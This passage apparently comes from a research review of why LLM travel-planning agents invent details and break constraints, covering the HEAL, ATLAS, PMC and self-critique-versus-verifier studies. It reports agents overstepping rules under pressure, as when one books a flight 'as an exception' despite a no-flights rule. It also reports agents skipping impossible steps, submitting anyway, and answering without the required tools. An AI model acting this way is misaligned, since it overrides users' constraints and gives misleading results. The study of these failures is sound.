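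Agents may lose track of prohibitions more easily than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that, as a conversation grew, agents increasingly did things they had been told not to do but kept doing things they had been told to do. The difference was significant in three of the four models with detailed data. One requirement was to begin each message with a status label, so every earlier message gave the model an example to copy, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The study did not test travel requests, but if the pattern holds there, agents would lose track of "no flights" more easily than "at least one Italian meal".

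### Requests that do not fit the environment

Agents also invent items when nothing in a short, complete input can satisfy the request. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 models household tasks and a list of the objects in the scene. The models had to translate each task into formal goals for a robot, such as a washing machine being on. The researchers then altered the task or the list in four ways:

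- They added an absent object to the task, such as a warning not to bump into a printer when there was no printer.
- They removed some of the objects that the task required.
- They replaced object names with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that every required object was absent.

The table gives the percentage of objects in the models' output that were not in the scene, for tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator.

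| Model | Original task | Absent object added | Required objects removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

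Removing objects shortens the input, so a long context cannot explain the increase. The models had a complete list of the objects present and still wrote goals for objects that were not on it. The errors in the renamed scenes are less serious, since a model that writes "bucket" for "pail" has identified the right object, although a robot controller that matches exact names would still fail.

A model could have a low hallucination rate without recognising the problem. One model, when asked to turn on a washing machine that was not in the scene, turned on the shower instead. Because the shower was in the scene, this did not count as a hallucination. Telling models which objects they had invented and asking them to revise their answers helped only partly. In the unrelated scenes, the hallucination rates for three smaller models fell from 39–53% to 17–38%.

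Newer models also continue with impossible tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took solvable tasks and removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human checkers confirmed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 altered tasks were impossible. The researchers told each agent to judge whether the task was feasible and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, the lowest rate of nine models, and Qwen3.5-9B continued on 73.9%.

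In 91 of 100 cases where an agent had continued and produced an answer that counted as correct, it had called none of the required tools. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised answers from public test sets. A travel-planning agent that fills a gap from memory would be doing something similar, but it would be right less often.

Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but the rate fell to 2.6% when it only planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. Cheng, Cai and colleagues suggest that separating planning from action helps because the planner has to list the abilities a task requires before anything happens, which reveals that a tool is missing. A planner that refused too readily would also have a low rate, so this figure alone does not show that the planner's judgement was better.

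Web agents make similar errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that had to find a nonexistent column in office software. Some invented buttons, while others skipped the impossible step and submitted the task anyway.

### Pressure to deliver a plan

Agents did not need urgency to continue with those tasks. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) examined whether pressure makes agents break more rules. They first extended TravelPlanner runs beyond 50 steps without corrective feedback and made tools return occasional errors or partial results. Both changes lowered compliance, more for hard constraints than for commonsense ones.

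Their main experiment used 1,000 tasks from TravelPlanner, two other agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios. The researchers made the goal conflict with a rule. In one travel task, the user urgently had to reach Tokyo by 09:00, but the rules prohibited flights and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The correct response was to refuse and explain why. After several searches, the agent wrote that it had to prioritise the user's arrival and booked a flight "as an exception". In a less urgent version of the task, it refused.

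The table gives the average percentage of applicable constraints that agents met at each step, across all four sets of tasks. The last three columns show attempts to improve compliance under high pressure.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Rules repeated | Self-critique | Pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 46.8 | – | – | 55.8 |
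| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 32.8 | 40.9 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3-70B | 43.1 | 39.7 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 32.2 | – | – | – |

Pressure isolation uses one model call to condense the user's messages and the tool errors into a neutral summary, and a second call to plan from that summary alone. It helped Gemini 2.5 Pro most, but raised GPT-4o's compliance by only 1.6 points. Repeating the rules worked better for Qwen3-32B. A separate check of the plan before execution improved results by 3.2% in preliminary tests.

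Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically give up compliance to achieve the goal. GPT-4o's goal success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0% under pressure, which fits this account. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose compliance fell the most, achieved fewer goals (58.5%, down from 66.3%), as did both Qwen models. The measure also counts a goal as achieved if the agent broke a rule to reach it.

Further evidence comes from GPT-4o's ratings of how far each agent's written reasoning justified breaking a rule. GPT-4o's own reasoning scored 4.6 out of 5, and Qwen3-8B's scored 1.6. The ratings agreed well with human ones, but a model's written reasons may not have determined its action.

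Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, repeat the same results table and add a mathematical model, so the later paper is not an independent replication. In the model, an agent chooses the action *a* with the lowest cost:

$$L(a) = P \cdot p_{\text{fail}}(a) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[a \text{ breaks a rule}]$$

*P* is the pressure, which grows with urgency and with the work remaining relative to the time or steps left. The other terms are the estimated chance that the action misses the goal, *p*<sub>fail</sub>, and a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, *λ*. Breaking the rule costs less when

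$$P \cdot \left[p_{\text{fail}}(\text{comply}) - p_{\text{fail}}(\text{break})\right] > \lambda$$

In the Tokyo task, if complying is certain to fail and flying is certain to succeed, the bracketed term equals 1 and the agent flies once *P* exceeds *λ*. Jiang and colleagues describe their formulas as conceptual and do not measure *P* or *λ*, so the experiments do not test this account against others.

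### Which causes the experiments separate

The evidence is strongest for missing information as a cause. Removing objects or tools causes agents to invent things or continue with impossible tasks, even when the input is short and the task isn't urgent. This supports the explanation that TravelPlanner's agents fill gaps left by incomplete searches, the first of the two routes to a hallucinated detail. It also shows that supplying every available fact is not enough if the agent doesn't recognise that a request is impossible.

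Long contexts plausibly confuse agents and lead to the second route, in which agents misreport facts they already have. The experiments do not isolate this cause, because the shortened travel data also contained fewer wrong options. Agents do use constraints weakly, in that they break rules in their input, but AdaPlanBench supports this more directly than attribution scores do.

Pressure is the hardest cause to separate from the others. Longer runs and faulty tools add both clutter and pressure, and pressure isolation removes both. Even the urgent Tokyo run included more retries than the calmer one. A cleaner test would use solvable requests, keep every tool result the same and change only a sentence about the deadline. If agents then broke more rules, neither missing information nor a longer context could explain it.

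## Component-removal studies: what a constraint manager, a checker and further search each add

An agent that invents details because its information is incomplete needs better searches, while an agent that overlooks a rule in its input needs its plans checked against that rule. Choi and colleagues at Google Cloud built ATLAS, a travel planner with parts for both purposes. They also ran it with a part removed or limited, so we can estimate how much each one adds.

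### How ATLAS builds a plan

One base model plays five roles in ATLAS, each with its own prompt. For a single request, the system works as follows:

1. The search agent calls tools in a ReAct loop and saves the results. The saved options form the domains *D*.
2. The constraint manager reads the request and the saved options and writes a numbered list of constraints, *C*.
3. The planner drafts an itinerary *σ* from the request, *D* and *C*. If earlier drafts failed, it also sees those drafts and the comments on them.
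4. The checker compares the draft with *C* and *D* and returns one of three verdicts. "Valid" ends the run. "Invalid" returns the draft to the planner with a list of faults, for up to *K* rounds. "Unsatisfiable" means that the options found so far do not allow a valid plan.
5. After an "unsatisfiable" verdict, or after *K* failed drafts, the search advisor works out what information is missing and lists further tool calls. The search agent runs them, and the process returns to step 2, up to *L* times.

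In the main experiments, *K* was 3 and *L* was 10. ATLAS could run up to 33 check rounds, three after the first search and three after each of up to ten further searches, but most requests needed no more than 15.

Choi and colleagues attribute the implicit (unstated) constraints in *C*, such as returning home, to the base model's general knowledge, but their prompts supply some of them. They instruct the constraint manager to always assume that the trip ends where it began. They instruct the checker to reject any detail absent from the search results and any day that lacks necessary transport, meals or lodging. These last two instructions closely match TravelPlanner's "Within Sandbox" and "Complete Information" tests, so the checker looks for invented and missing items even without a constraint manager.

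The checker is a language model, and its approval does not guarantee that a plan is valid. ATLAS delivered a plan for every request in the validation set, but fewer than half of the plans were valid under the benchmark's rules.

### Two trips, step by step

In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, a traveller wants to go from Pittsburgh to Baltimore on 4–6 March 2022 and spend at most $1,200. The first search found lodgings, restaurants, attractions and one transport record, for the outbound drive, which takes just under four hours and costs $20. The constraint manager wrote seven constraints, including that the lodging's minimum stay must be two nights or less, that the trip must return to Pittsburgh and that the round trip by car costs $40.

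The planner's first plan had the traveller drive both ways. The checker labelled the request unsatisfiable because the search results contained no drive back from Baltimore to Pittsburgh. An "invalid" verdict would have been little use, since the planner would have had to redraft from the same options, none of which covered the return journey. The search advisor then requested flights in both directions, and the planner chose F3969954 out and F3994096 back. The checker accepted this second plan.

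The checker's objection is debatable, because if the traveller can drive there, they can presumably drive back. The constraint manager had already calculated the cost of the return drive. The checker applied its prompt literally, and the search advisor then requested flights instead of the missing driving record. As a result, the traveller lands in Baltimore at 17:49 and has time only for dinner on the first day, whereas the rejected plan included lunch and a visit to the Inner Harbor.

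A second example, a trip for five from Charlotte to Hilton Head, shows why one round of checking may not be enough. After a further search had added flights, the planner again proposed driving both ways, and the checker rejected the return drive as unsupported. The planner replaced that drive with a flight, but this created a new fault, because the travellers would have left their car in Hilton Head. The checker rejected that draft too. The third draft used flights in both directions and passed.

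The constraint manager also made a mistake on this trip. The first search had found only a driving record, so the manager wrote that the travellers must drive, which nobody had asked for. After the flight search, it wrote a new list that allowed driving or flying.

### Results on single requests

Choi and colleagues compared ATLAS with four other methods on TravelPlanner, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model and allowing each method at most 120 tool calls. Reflexion has the model write down lessons from failed attempts, and EvoAgent generates a team of agents with an evolutionary algorithm. Both were designed to plan from supplied information, so the researchers added a ReAct search to each. Another method, PMC, divides the request among several agents. The table gives percentages for the 180 validation requests, except in the last column, which covers the 1,000 test requests.

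| Method | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate | Final pass rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.6 | 46.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| ReAct + Reflexion | 27.2 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| ReAct + EvoAgent | 23.9 | 40.6 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| PMC | 30.6 | 37.2 | 23.3 | 21.1 |
| ATLAS | 48.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 | 35.0 |

ATLAS led the next-best method by 21.1 percentage points on the validation requests and by 12.3 on the test requests. Its score was 9.4 points lower on the test requests, while ReAct's was only 1.1 points lower. The removal experiments all use the validation requests, so removing a component might have a smaller effect on the test requests.

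Later systems score higher than ATLAS. Bui and colleagues report 52.7% on the test set for HiMAP-Travel, which uses a small model trained for the task. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.6% on the validation set with GPT-4o, an older model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its system removes options that break the budget or other constraints before the model chooses, which makes the model's task much easier. ATLAS remains useful here because Choi and colleagues varied its constraint manager, check rounds and searches separately.

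### Removing the constraint manager

The table below gives the results for each version of ATLAS, again as percentages of the 180 validation requests. The last column gives the final pass rate as a number of plans.

| Version | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then plan, no checks | 26.1 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 32 |
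| 1 check round | 42.2 | 53.3 | 29.4 | 53 |
| 3 check rounds | 40.0 | 61.7 | 31.1 | 56 |
| 5 check rounds | 40.0 | 58.9 | 32.2 | 58 |
| 3 check rounds, 1 further search | 45.6 | 71.7 | 40.6 | 73 |
| 3 check rounds, 3 further searches | 46.1 | 73.3 | 42.8 | 77 |
| 3 check rounds, 5 further searches | 47.8 | 76.7 | 44.4 | 80 |
| Full system without constraint manager | 41.7 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 54 |
| Full system | 48.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 | 80 |

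Removing the constraint manager lowered the final pass rate from 44.4% to 30.0%, a loss of 26 valid plans. The share of plans that met every hard constraint fell by 14.4 points, about twice the drop in the share that met every commonsense constraint. This is probably because the checker's prompt already covers invented and missing items, which are the same kinds of fault on every trip, whereas budgets and house rules differ between requests. The checker still saw the request and the search results, so the loss measures the benefit of listing the constraints explicitly, beyond having them somewhere in the input.

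Invented items may also account for some of the fall in the hard-constraint rate, because a plan that contains one automatically fails that test. Choi and colleagues do not break down this version's failures by constraint, so the two effects are hard to separate. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of check rounds. The caption for this comparison gives five, but the full system's scores are identical to those in the main results, for which the text gives three.

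Failures are broken down by constraint for the version with no checks or further searches and for the full system. Between the two, failures to respect a lodging's minimum stay fell from 33 to 4. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the constraint manager, which usually puts the minimum stay near the top of its list. That is plausible, but the comparison adds the checker and the further searches at the same time. The scoring is unlikely to explain the fall, because a system that stops inventing lodgings should, if anything, have more chances to fail this test.

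### Why extra check rounds stop helping

One round of checking produced most of the gain, raising the number of valid plans from 32 to 53, equivalent to repairing about 14% of the 148 failures. Three rounds gave 56 valid plans and five gave 58. If each later round had repaired the same share of the remaining failures, the totals would have been about 86 and 111. The failures left after the first round are evidently harder to repair by revision.

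Choi and colleagues attribute the plateau to missing information. A planner that has no information about a return journey can't find one by redrafting the trip. The results for further searches support this explanation. With one further search and at most six check rounds, ATLAS produced 73 valid plans, compared with 58 with five check rounds and no further search. The two versions had nearly the same number of chances to revise, so the difference must come mostly from what happened between rounds. ATLAS ran a new search then, but it also rewrote its list of constraints and restarted the planner without its failed drafts, and either of these changes could also have helped.

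A second possible explanation is that the loop can stop before it reaches *K* rounds. If the checker wrongly accepts a draft, that draft gets no further rounds, however high *K* is. The checker is also instructed to end the loop by declaring a request unsatisfiable if a draft repeats an earlier type of failure. This explanation depends partly on how often language models wrongly accept flawed plans, which experiments comparing a model's own critique with an independent checker address more directly.

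The gains from further searches also level off. The first added 17 valid plans, the next two added four and the two after that added three. The full system, which could run ten further searches, produced no more valid plans than the version limited to five.

The first check round raised the final pass rate by either 8.9 or 11.7 points, depending on the baseline. Choi and colleagues use a baseline of 20.6% in their text, which is ReAct's score in the main results, but their detailed table gives 17.8%. Both rates correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180 (37 and 32), so different denominators do not explain the discrepancy. The figures probably come from separate runs. If so, two runs of the same method differed by five valid plans, as many as ATLAS gained by going from one check round to five.

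It is also unclear whether the constraint manager was active in the experiments on check rounds, but it probably was. The experiments on further searches start from the version with three check rounds and reach the full system's 44.4%, well above the 30.0% that ATLAS achieved without the manager. If the manager was active, the gain from "one check round" is the combined gain from a list of constraints and a single check against it.

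### Time and tokens

The next table gives the median running time in minutes and, after the comma, the median number of output tokens in thousands.

| Method | 3-day trip | 5-day trip | 7-day trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1.4, 1.1 | 2.8, 1.4 | 3.8, 1.8 |
| ReAct + Reflexion | 2.3, 0.8 | 4.4, 1.6 | 5.4, 2.0 |
| ReAct + EvoAgent | 3.4, 7.1 | 7.1, 19.4 | 8.8, 22.9 |
| PMC | 2.9, 6.7 | 7.2, 12.7 | 8.4, 16.6 |
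| ATLAS | 4.1, 9.5 | 8.3, 19.3 | 8.0, 24.1 |

The median ATLAS run took two to three times as long as ReAct and wrote about nine to fourteen times as many tokens. A quarter of the 5-day requests took more than 26 minutes, and a quarter used more than 63,000 output tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues give median times of about 6 minutes for 3-day trips and 15 minutes for longer ones, which does not match these figures. They also found that the planner used the most resources, while the checker and the constraint manager used comparatively few.

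### PMC: dividing the task and its constraints

*Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes PMC, a system in which a manager agent splits the request into sub-tasks and records which ones depend on others. Choosing a hotel, for example, depends on knowing the destination. The manager assigns each sub-task to an executor, an agent with the relevant search tools. Before an executor starts, a supervisor rewrites its instructions using the results of the sub-tasks it depends on, so that "find a hotel in city B" might become "find a hotel in New York near John F. Kennedy International Airport". Finally, a deliverer agent combines the results into a plan.

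PMC's manager sorts the constraints into local ones, which a single sub-task can satisfy, and global ones. Executors handle the local constraints while they search, and the deliverer handles the global ones at the end. The manager writes its constraints before any search, whereas ATLAS's constraint manager writes them after it and can include rules that appear only in the search results. PMC also has no separate checker that could send a finished plan back.

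Zhang and colleagues tested PMC with GPT-4 on 308 test requests for 3-day trips. They told the planning agents about two of TravelPlanner's more unusual rules, including the ban on repeating a restaurant. The table compares PMC with ReAct and with GPT-4 planning directly from supplied information. The ranges show the lowest and highest percentages across easy, medium and hard requests.

| Test | ReAct | PMC | Information supplied |
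|---|---|---|---|
| Within Sandbox | 22–33 | 70–76 | 83–90 |
| Complete Information | 82–87 | 79–80 | 100 |
| Minimum Nights Stay | 44–67 | 89–96 | 54–62 |
| Budget | 10–14 | 42–47 | 15–50 |
| Final pass rate | 2–4 | 35–43 | 4–30 |

PMC invented items more often and left out more details than the planner that received all the information, but it was much better at meeting minimum-stay requirements. Zhang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the division of labour, because an executor that only has to find a hotel can rule out unsuitable ones as it searches. ATLAS, which has a quite different design, almost eliminated minimum-stay errors. In both systems, one agent states the constraints explicitly before another plans around them, which may explain why both handled minimum stays well.

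PMC's headline final pass rate is 42.68%, but this seems to be the score for hard requests alone. The average across the three difficulty levels is about 40.3%. Without the extra rules, PMC's rate was 22.4%, compared with 0.65% for ReAct. The main experiments test PMC only as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from sorting the constraints and how much from splitting up the searches.

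### A shared notebook and an orchestrator

Dividing a task among agents can lose facts, because one agent finds the details and another writes the plan. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025) measured this loss in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*. Their system has four expert agents, one each for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Each expert sees only its own search results and reports its choices in a shared conversation, from which another agent compiles the plan. One version of the system also saves every search result word for word in a notebook and gives it to the compiling agent.

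With GPT-4o as the base model and no notebook, 17.5% of plans contained at least one invented item. The notebook reduced errors from hallucinated details by only 18%, but it cut invented flight numbers by more than half. A model can easily miscopy flight numbers from a long conversation, and the notebook gave the compiler the original record. These reductions are fairly direct evidence that agents misreport facts they have already found.

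The notebook had a larger effect on hard constraints, raising the share of individual constraints that the plans met from 12.9% to 39.8%. Fewer than a fifth of the original plans contained an invented item, so the automatic failure rule can explain only part of this rise. The rest probably came from saved prices and house rules, which the compiler needs to stay within a budget or choose a suitable room and which the experts may not have mentioned in the conversation. ATLAS and the original TravelPlanner agents already save their search results, so this experiment measures the value of a feature that the ATLAS experiments did not test.

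Ou and colleagues then replaced the fixed order of speakers with an orchestrator, an agent that reads the conversation and chooses which expert acts next. An expert can therefore revise its choice after a conflict appears. For example, if the only restaurant with vegetarian food pushes the trip over budget, the orchestrator can return to the transport expert for a cheaper flight, much as ATLAS's search advisor can reopen a search. The orchestrator went back to the transport and hotel experts about 0.65 times per task each, and hardly ever to the other two. Hotel constraint failures fell from 24.5% to 11.0% and transport constraint failures from 18.2% to 13.2%, but restaurant constraint failures rose from 3.9% to 6.3%.

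The next table gives the effect on whole plans. Every rate is a multiple of 1.25%, which implies a sample of 80 requests.

| Base model | Version | Plans delivered | Final pass rate | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fixed order, no notebook | 97.5% | 1.25% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Fixed order, notebook | 96.25% | 5.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Orchestrator, notebook | 83.75% | 6.25% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed order, notebook | 96.25% | 15.0% | 12 |
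| Claude Sonnet 4 | Orchestrator, notebook | 87.5% | 25.0% | 20 |

The orchestrator helped Claude Sonnet 4 much more than GPT-4o. With both models, it also led to more runs that reached the conversation-length limit without delivering a plan. Ou and colleagues introduced the orchestrator together with a self-reflection prompt, so these results reflect their combined effect.

### Small samples and single runs

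Several of these gains amount to only a few plans. A simple test shows how easily chance could produce them. When two versions of a system attempt the same requests, only the requests on which they differ carry information. If neither version were better, each such request would be equally likely to favour either one. Suppose that the new version gains *d* valid plans and loses none. The probability of a result at least as one-sided, in either direction, is then

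$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

This is the most favourable case for the new version, because any request it newly fails would weaken the evidence. For the notebook, *d* is 3 and *p* is 0.25, so the rise in the final pass rate from 1.25% to 5% could easily be chance. The much larger change in individual hard constraints is better evidence that the notebook helps. For ATLAS's gain from one check round to five, *p* is 0.06 at best. For the orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4, *p* is 0.008 at best, but it would be 0.08 if 12 requests improved and four got worse. Ou and colleagues do not report how many requests changed in each direction.

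The evidence for the constraint manager's effect is stronger. Even in the least favourable case, where the versions with and without it solved none of the same requests, a difference of 26 plans would give *p* of about 0.03.

Repeating the whole experiment is a better safeguard. Zhang and colleagues ran each request once, and Choi and colleagues do not report how much their scores vary between runs. Bui and colleagues ran their systems with four random seeds, and their baseline, an agent that plans one day after another, scored between 32.5% and 50.4% on the test set. A researcher who saw only the best of those runs would have concluded that HiMAP-Travel, at 52.7%, offered almost no improvement. Much of this variation probably comes from training the model. ATLAS involves no training, so its scores may be more stable.

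### Extra computation as a rival explanation

Removing a component usually also removes the computation it used. ATLAS generates about ten times as many tokens as ReAct, and a simpler agent might also do better if it could generate that many. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same reasoning-token budget. They also found that budget settings do not reliably control computation, particularly in Gemini 2.5, the model family behind ATLAS's best results.

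The choice of baseline strongly affects such comparisons. In one set of results that *PACE* (2026) analyses, multi-agent systems beat a single agent in 42% of comparisons when the agent answered once, but in only 25% when it answered several times and took the most common answer. The 25% figure is biased against the multi-agent systems because it uses the single agent's best recorded score. In other results, two multi-agent methods beat repeated sampling by 1.3 and 2.7 points at comparable computation.

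EvoAgent is a rough control for ATLAS's token use. It wrote nearly the same number of tokens as ATLAS on 5-day trips, yet its final pass rate over all trips was 12.2%, so using more tokens does not help by itself. But EvoAgent used its tokens to plan from the results of a single search. A closer control would run ReAct's full search and planning several times, up to the same number of tokens as ATLAS, and have ATLAS's checker choose among the plans. Extra tokens are a less plausible explanation for the gain from further searches, because an agent cannot work out by reasoning a flight number it has never looked up.

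### Parts that depend on one another

The losses from removing different parts do not add up to the gain from the whole system. ATLAS lost 14.4 points without the constraint manager and 13.3 without further searches. These losses total 27.8 points when summed before rounding, which is more than ATLAS's lead over ReAct of 23.9 or 26.7 points, depending on the baseline.

A short calculation shows why. Assume that the constraint manager was active in the experiments on check rounds. Let *Y*<sub>11</sub> be the final pass rate with both the manager and further searches, *Y*<sub>10</sub> the rate with the manager only, *Y*<sub>01</sub> the rate with further searches only and *Y*<sub>00</sub> the rate with neither, all with check rounds. The interaction, or the amount by which the two parts together exceed the sum of their separate effects, is

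$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} = 44.4 - 31.1 - 30.0 + Y_{00} = Y_{00} - 16.7$$

Choi and colleagues did not measure *Y*<sub>00</sub>, but ReAct reached 17.8% with no checks. Unless check rounds make plans worse, the interaction is therefore positive, meaning that each part adds more when the other is present. If *Y*<sub>00</sub> were 25%, for example, the manager would add 6.1 points without further searches and 14.4 points with them. The Pittsburgh trip suggests how this could happen. The checker flagged the missing return journey, citing the constraint that the trip must end in Pittsburgh, and this led to the search for flights.

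*Towards Embodied Air-Ground Cooperative Object Search* (2026) tests all four combinations of two components in a system that searches for objects from the air and on the ground. Out of 300 searches per combination, 92 succeeded with neither component, 89 with one component alone, 103 with the other alone, and 113 with both. Only the version with both was significantly better than the baseline, so testing each component alone would have suggested that neither was worth including.

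Bui and colleagues' removal experiments show how misleading a list of losses can be. HiMAP-Travel has a coordinator that divides the trip among agents, each of which plans one day at the same time as the others. A program tracks their shared budget and bookings, and a bargaining procedure lets an agent reject an unworkable assignment. Removing the coordinator, the program, the parallel planning or the bargaining cost 13.0, 9.6, 7.2 and 3.9 points on the validation set. These losses total 33.6 points, although the full system beat its baseline by only 7.2. Without the coordinator, it scored 39.8%, below the baseline's 45.6%. Agents that plan different days at the same time need something to divide the budget between them, whereas an agent that plans the days in order does not. Part of what the coordinator contributes is therefore a solution to a problem that the design itself created. (An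 appendix gives slightly larger losses for the coordinator and the program.)

Parts can also duplicate each other's work, which makes each look less useful than it is. Jeong and colleagues' agent writes down what should be true after its next action, acts, and then checks whether it is true. When they replaced the check with automatic approval, the agent's score fell by 76% on HotpotQA, a test of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, but by only 22% on TravelPlanner. They attribute the smaller loss to a filter that removes unsuitable options before the agent chooses, which leaves the check fewer errors to catch. These percentages are approximate because they calculated the scores by rescaling recorded runs instead of running the reduced system.

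## Controlled comparisons of feedback sources: the model's own critique against an independent checker

When a planner writes a better draft after a checker rejects the first, the improvement could have several causes. The checker's comments may help the planner see what to fix. The checker may also filter out bad drafts until the planner produces a good one, or the planner may simply benefit from another try. ATLAS's check rounds combine all three. To separate these effects, researchers have changed the source of the feedback while keeping the planner the same, mostly on puzzles where a program can judge every plan exactly.

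### GPT-4 and the plan validator VAL

The early experiments, by a group at Arizona State University, used the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld and a program called VAL. VAL carries out a plan one action at a time. If an action is impossible, VAL reports the action and the unmet condition, such as the requirement that a block have nothing on top of it before the agent lifts it. If every action works but the final arrangement is wrong, VAL lists the missing goals. VAL is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the rules it encodes.

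In 2023 the group retested GPT-4 on 100 problems it had failed, 50 from Blocksworld and 50 from Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages. GPT-4 received VAL's report on each failed plan and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of the Logistics problems (70%), after three to four rounds on average. It solved only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The setup combined VAL's comments, its filtering of plans and extra attempts, so these results show that the combination works but not how much each part contributed.

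*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) then replaced VAL with a second GPT-4 prompt that judged each plan and explained its faults.

| Method | Blocksworld problems solved | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 checks its own drafts | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL checks the drafts | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

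Self-critique helped a little, and some of that gain may come from the extra drafts. Of the 45 runs that ended with an invalid plan, GPT-4 had approved the plan in 38 (84%). That figure overstates how often GPT-4 approves invalid plans, because a run stops as soon as it approves a draft, and the count leaves out the invalid drafts it rejected earlier. The 100 runs produced about 348 drafts, of which GPT-4 approved 92 (54 valid and 38 invalid). If nearly all the drafts it rejected were invalid, it wrongly approved about 13% of invalid drafts. Even that rate produces many invalid final plans, because each rejection leads to a new draft that may also be invalid and be approved.

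### Repeated guessing without any critique

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated GPT-4's self-critique into three parts: judging an answer, writing the critique and using it. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. Two were the Blocksworld puzzles. The others were the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour.

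In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 received all its earlier attempts and had up to 15 rounds. In the guessing conditions, it received the original question repeatedly, with no history or comments, until the sound verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
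| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-4 critiques itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Sound verifier, up to 15 guesses | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Sound verifier, up to 25 guesses | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Extra attempts helped very little without a reliable way to choose among them, as the second row shows, but they helped a great deal with a sound verifier, even when GPT-4 never saw a critique. On three of the four puzzles, 25 guesses beat every kind of feedback, and guessing uses fewer tokens per attempt because the prompt does not grow. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

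Blocksworld does not fit this conclusion well. GPT-4 reached 87% when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 68% when given the same number of guesses without feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction, 86% against 74%, on 50 problems. One possible explanation is that an error message in Blocksworld nearly specifies the repair, because if a block is covered, the planner has to move whatever is on top. When two coloured points clash, the planner has to choose which one to change, and either change may cause a new clash. Travel plans contain both kinds of fault, such as a missing return flight, which has an obvious repair, and an overspent budget, which does not.

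GPT-4's judgements explain why self-critique made three of the puzzles worse.

| Puzzle | Invalid answers accepted | Valid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost every correct answer and then wrote worse ones. Its critiques cited edges that did not exist and often missed the real conflicts.

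### The ceiling that a fallible checker sets

False acceptances limit the quality of whatever leaves the loop. Let each draft be valid with probability *p*, and let the checker accept valid drafts at rate *t* and invalid ones at rate *f*. A draft is valid and accepted with probability *pt*, and invalid but accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

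$$\Pr(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

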